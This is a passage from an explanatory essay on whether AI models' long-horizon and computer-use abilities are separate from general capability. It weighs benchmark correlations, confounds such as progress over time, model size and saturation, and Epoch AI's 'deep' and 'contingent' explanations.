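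Two percentages from one model can't show that these abilities are separate, because the tests may differ in difficulty. In Epoch AI's formula with an *α* of 1, a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath means that the model's capability is 3.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 21% on the Remote Labor Index means that it's 1.3 units below. A single ability fits both results exactly if the Remote Labor Index is five units harder than FrontierMath. Any two scores from one model can be explained in the same way.

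The tests also have different rules for success. A FrontierMath problem has one answer that a program can check, while judges can fail an otherwise good freelance project because of one ugly drawing. If the judges accepted any project that a client could fix in ten minutes, Astra's 21% score would rise without any change in its abilities.

Two models whose ranking reverses between tasks are much better evidence that these abilities are separate from general intelligence. If one model is clearly better at maths and another is clearly better at freelance work, no single number can rank them correctly on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 are an example, since Sonnet clicks more precisely and Opus reasons better.

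Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on OSWorld but were far apart on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The gap could reflect a separate ability to do long tasks, or the tie could reflect a limit of OSWorld. *A benchmark is a sensor* suggests that a test whose questions are all about equally hard can distinguish models only near that level of difficulty. Both models may have been above the level OSWorld could measure, with Astra much further above it.

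The FrontierMath contrast does show that what is difficult for AI differs from what is difficult for people. Few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem, while ordinary freelancers had finished every project in the Remote Labor Index. It would be reasonable to trust a person with Astra's maths results to edit a video or follow a client's instructions, but it is not safe to assume the same of an AI model.

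### Why the correlations can mislead

Many of the correlations come from very few models, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. Taking the median over many pairs removes only some of this noise, because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

Progress over time also inflates the correlations. Across a primary school, children's height and reading ability are strongly correlated because older children are taller and read better. Within a single class, the correlation almost disappears. Comparing AI models from different years is like comparing children across the whole school, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything, even if its developers improved each skill separately.

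Improvement over time can by itself produce a high correlation between two tests. Suppose models appear in five yearly generations, and each generation averages two points more than the last on both tests. Within a generation, scores typically vary by one point around the average, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all five generations, the correlation is still 0.89. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as examples of benchmarks whose high correlations partly reflect this problem. It may also explain much of the index's success at predicting time horizons.

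Larger models may also be better at many separate abilities, which can make those abilities look like one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a large public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. When he let size influence several capabilities directly, the dominant factor disappeared and the analysis fitted the data better.

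Saturation, by contrast, makes abilities look more separate than they are. Once every model scores around 95%, the remaining differences come largely from faulty questions and luck, which don't carry over to other tests. Krakauer found that the general factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He suggests that models had begun to specialise. But he had only four models from the later period. The four benchmarks were also older tests that such models had nearly mastered, so saturation could have produced much of the fall.

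Comparing only models with similar scores causes a related problem. APTBench's six models differed by no more than two points on MMLU, so their MMLU scores could hardly have predicted a 30-point difference on any other measure. Similarly, height doesn't predict success well among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The APTBench result still matters to anyone choosing between such models, but it doesn't mean that knowledge and agentic skill are unrelated across models in general.

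### Separate in which sense?

Long-horizon ability and computer use are by definition separate from skill at short problems. GSM-Agent shows that the difference matters in practice, because models failed to gather the facts needed for sums they could easily do.

Statistically, success on long software tasks mostly follows general capability. The index predicts time horizons well across several years of models, science questions alone predict them fairly well, and PACE can rank current models on shorter agentic tasks using 100 questions. The overlap is smaller among models of the same generation, because years of progress don't inflate the correlations. For comparing those models, a general score is a useful first guess but can't replace testing them on the tasks in question.

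Computer use is more separate from general intelligence, since it lagged about two years behind maths and software, and models with stronger reasoning have sometimes been worse at clicking. But the best general models now lead at computer use too, so it seems to improve with general ability. The evidence is weaker than for software, because PACE had no computer-use benchmark and METR's time-horizon estimates for computer use were rough.

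The least certain part is why scores on different tasks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything.

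Computer use partly fits the contingent world. For example, practice on simulated screens can greatly improve a model's grounding. Agentic skill also depends on what developers choose to train. Among base models of similar size and design, Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B on questions drawn from software agents' work, and they attribute such gaps mainly to training data. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world because it matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

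None of this rules out a large shared ability. Anthropic found in 2024 that computer-use training on a few simple programs generalised quickly, which would be surprising if every program required its own skill. Specialised training may mostly help a model apply abilities it already has. Most likely, long-horizon work and computer use rely mainly on the same underlying abilities as other tasks but also need some training of their own.

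Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether models' scores on it follow their general capability. A close match would favour the deep world, and a weak one the contingent world. The test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what developers train their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.
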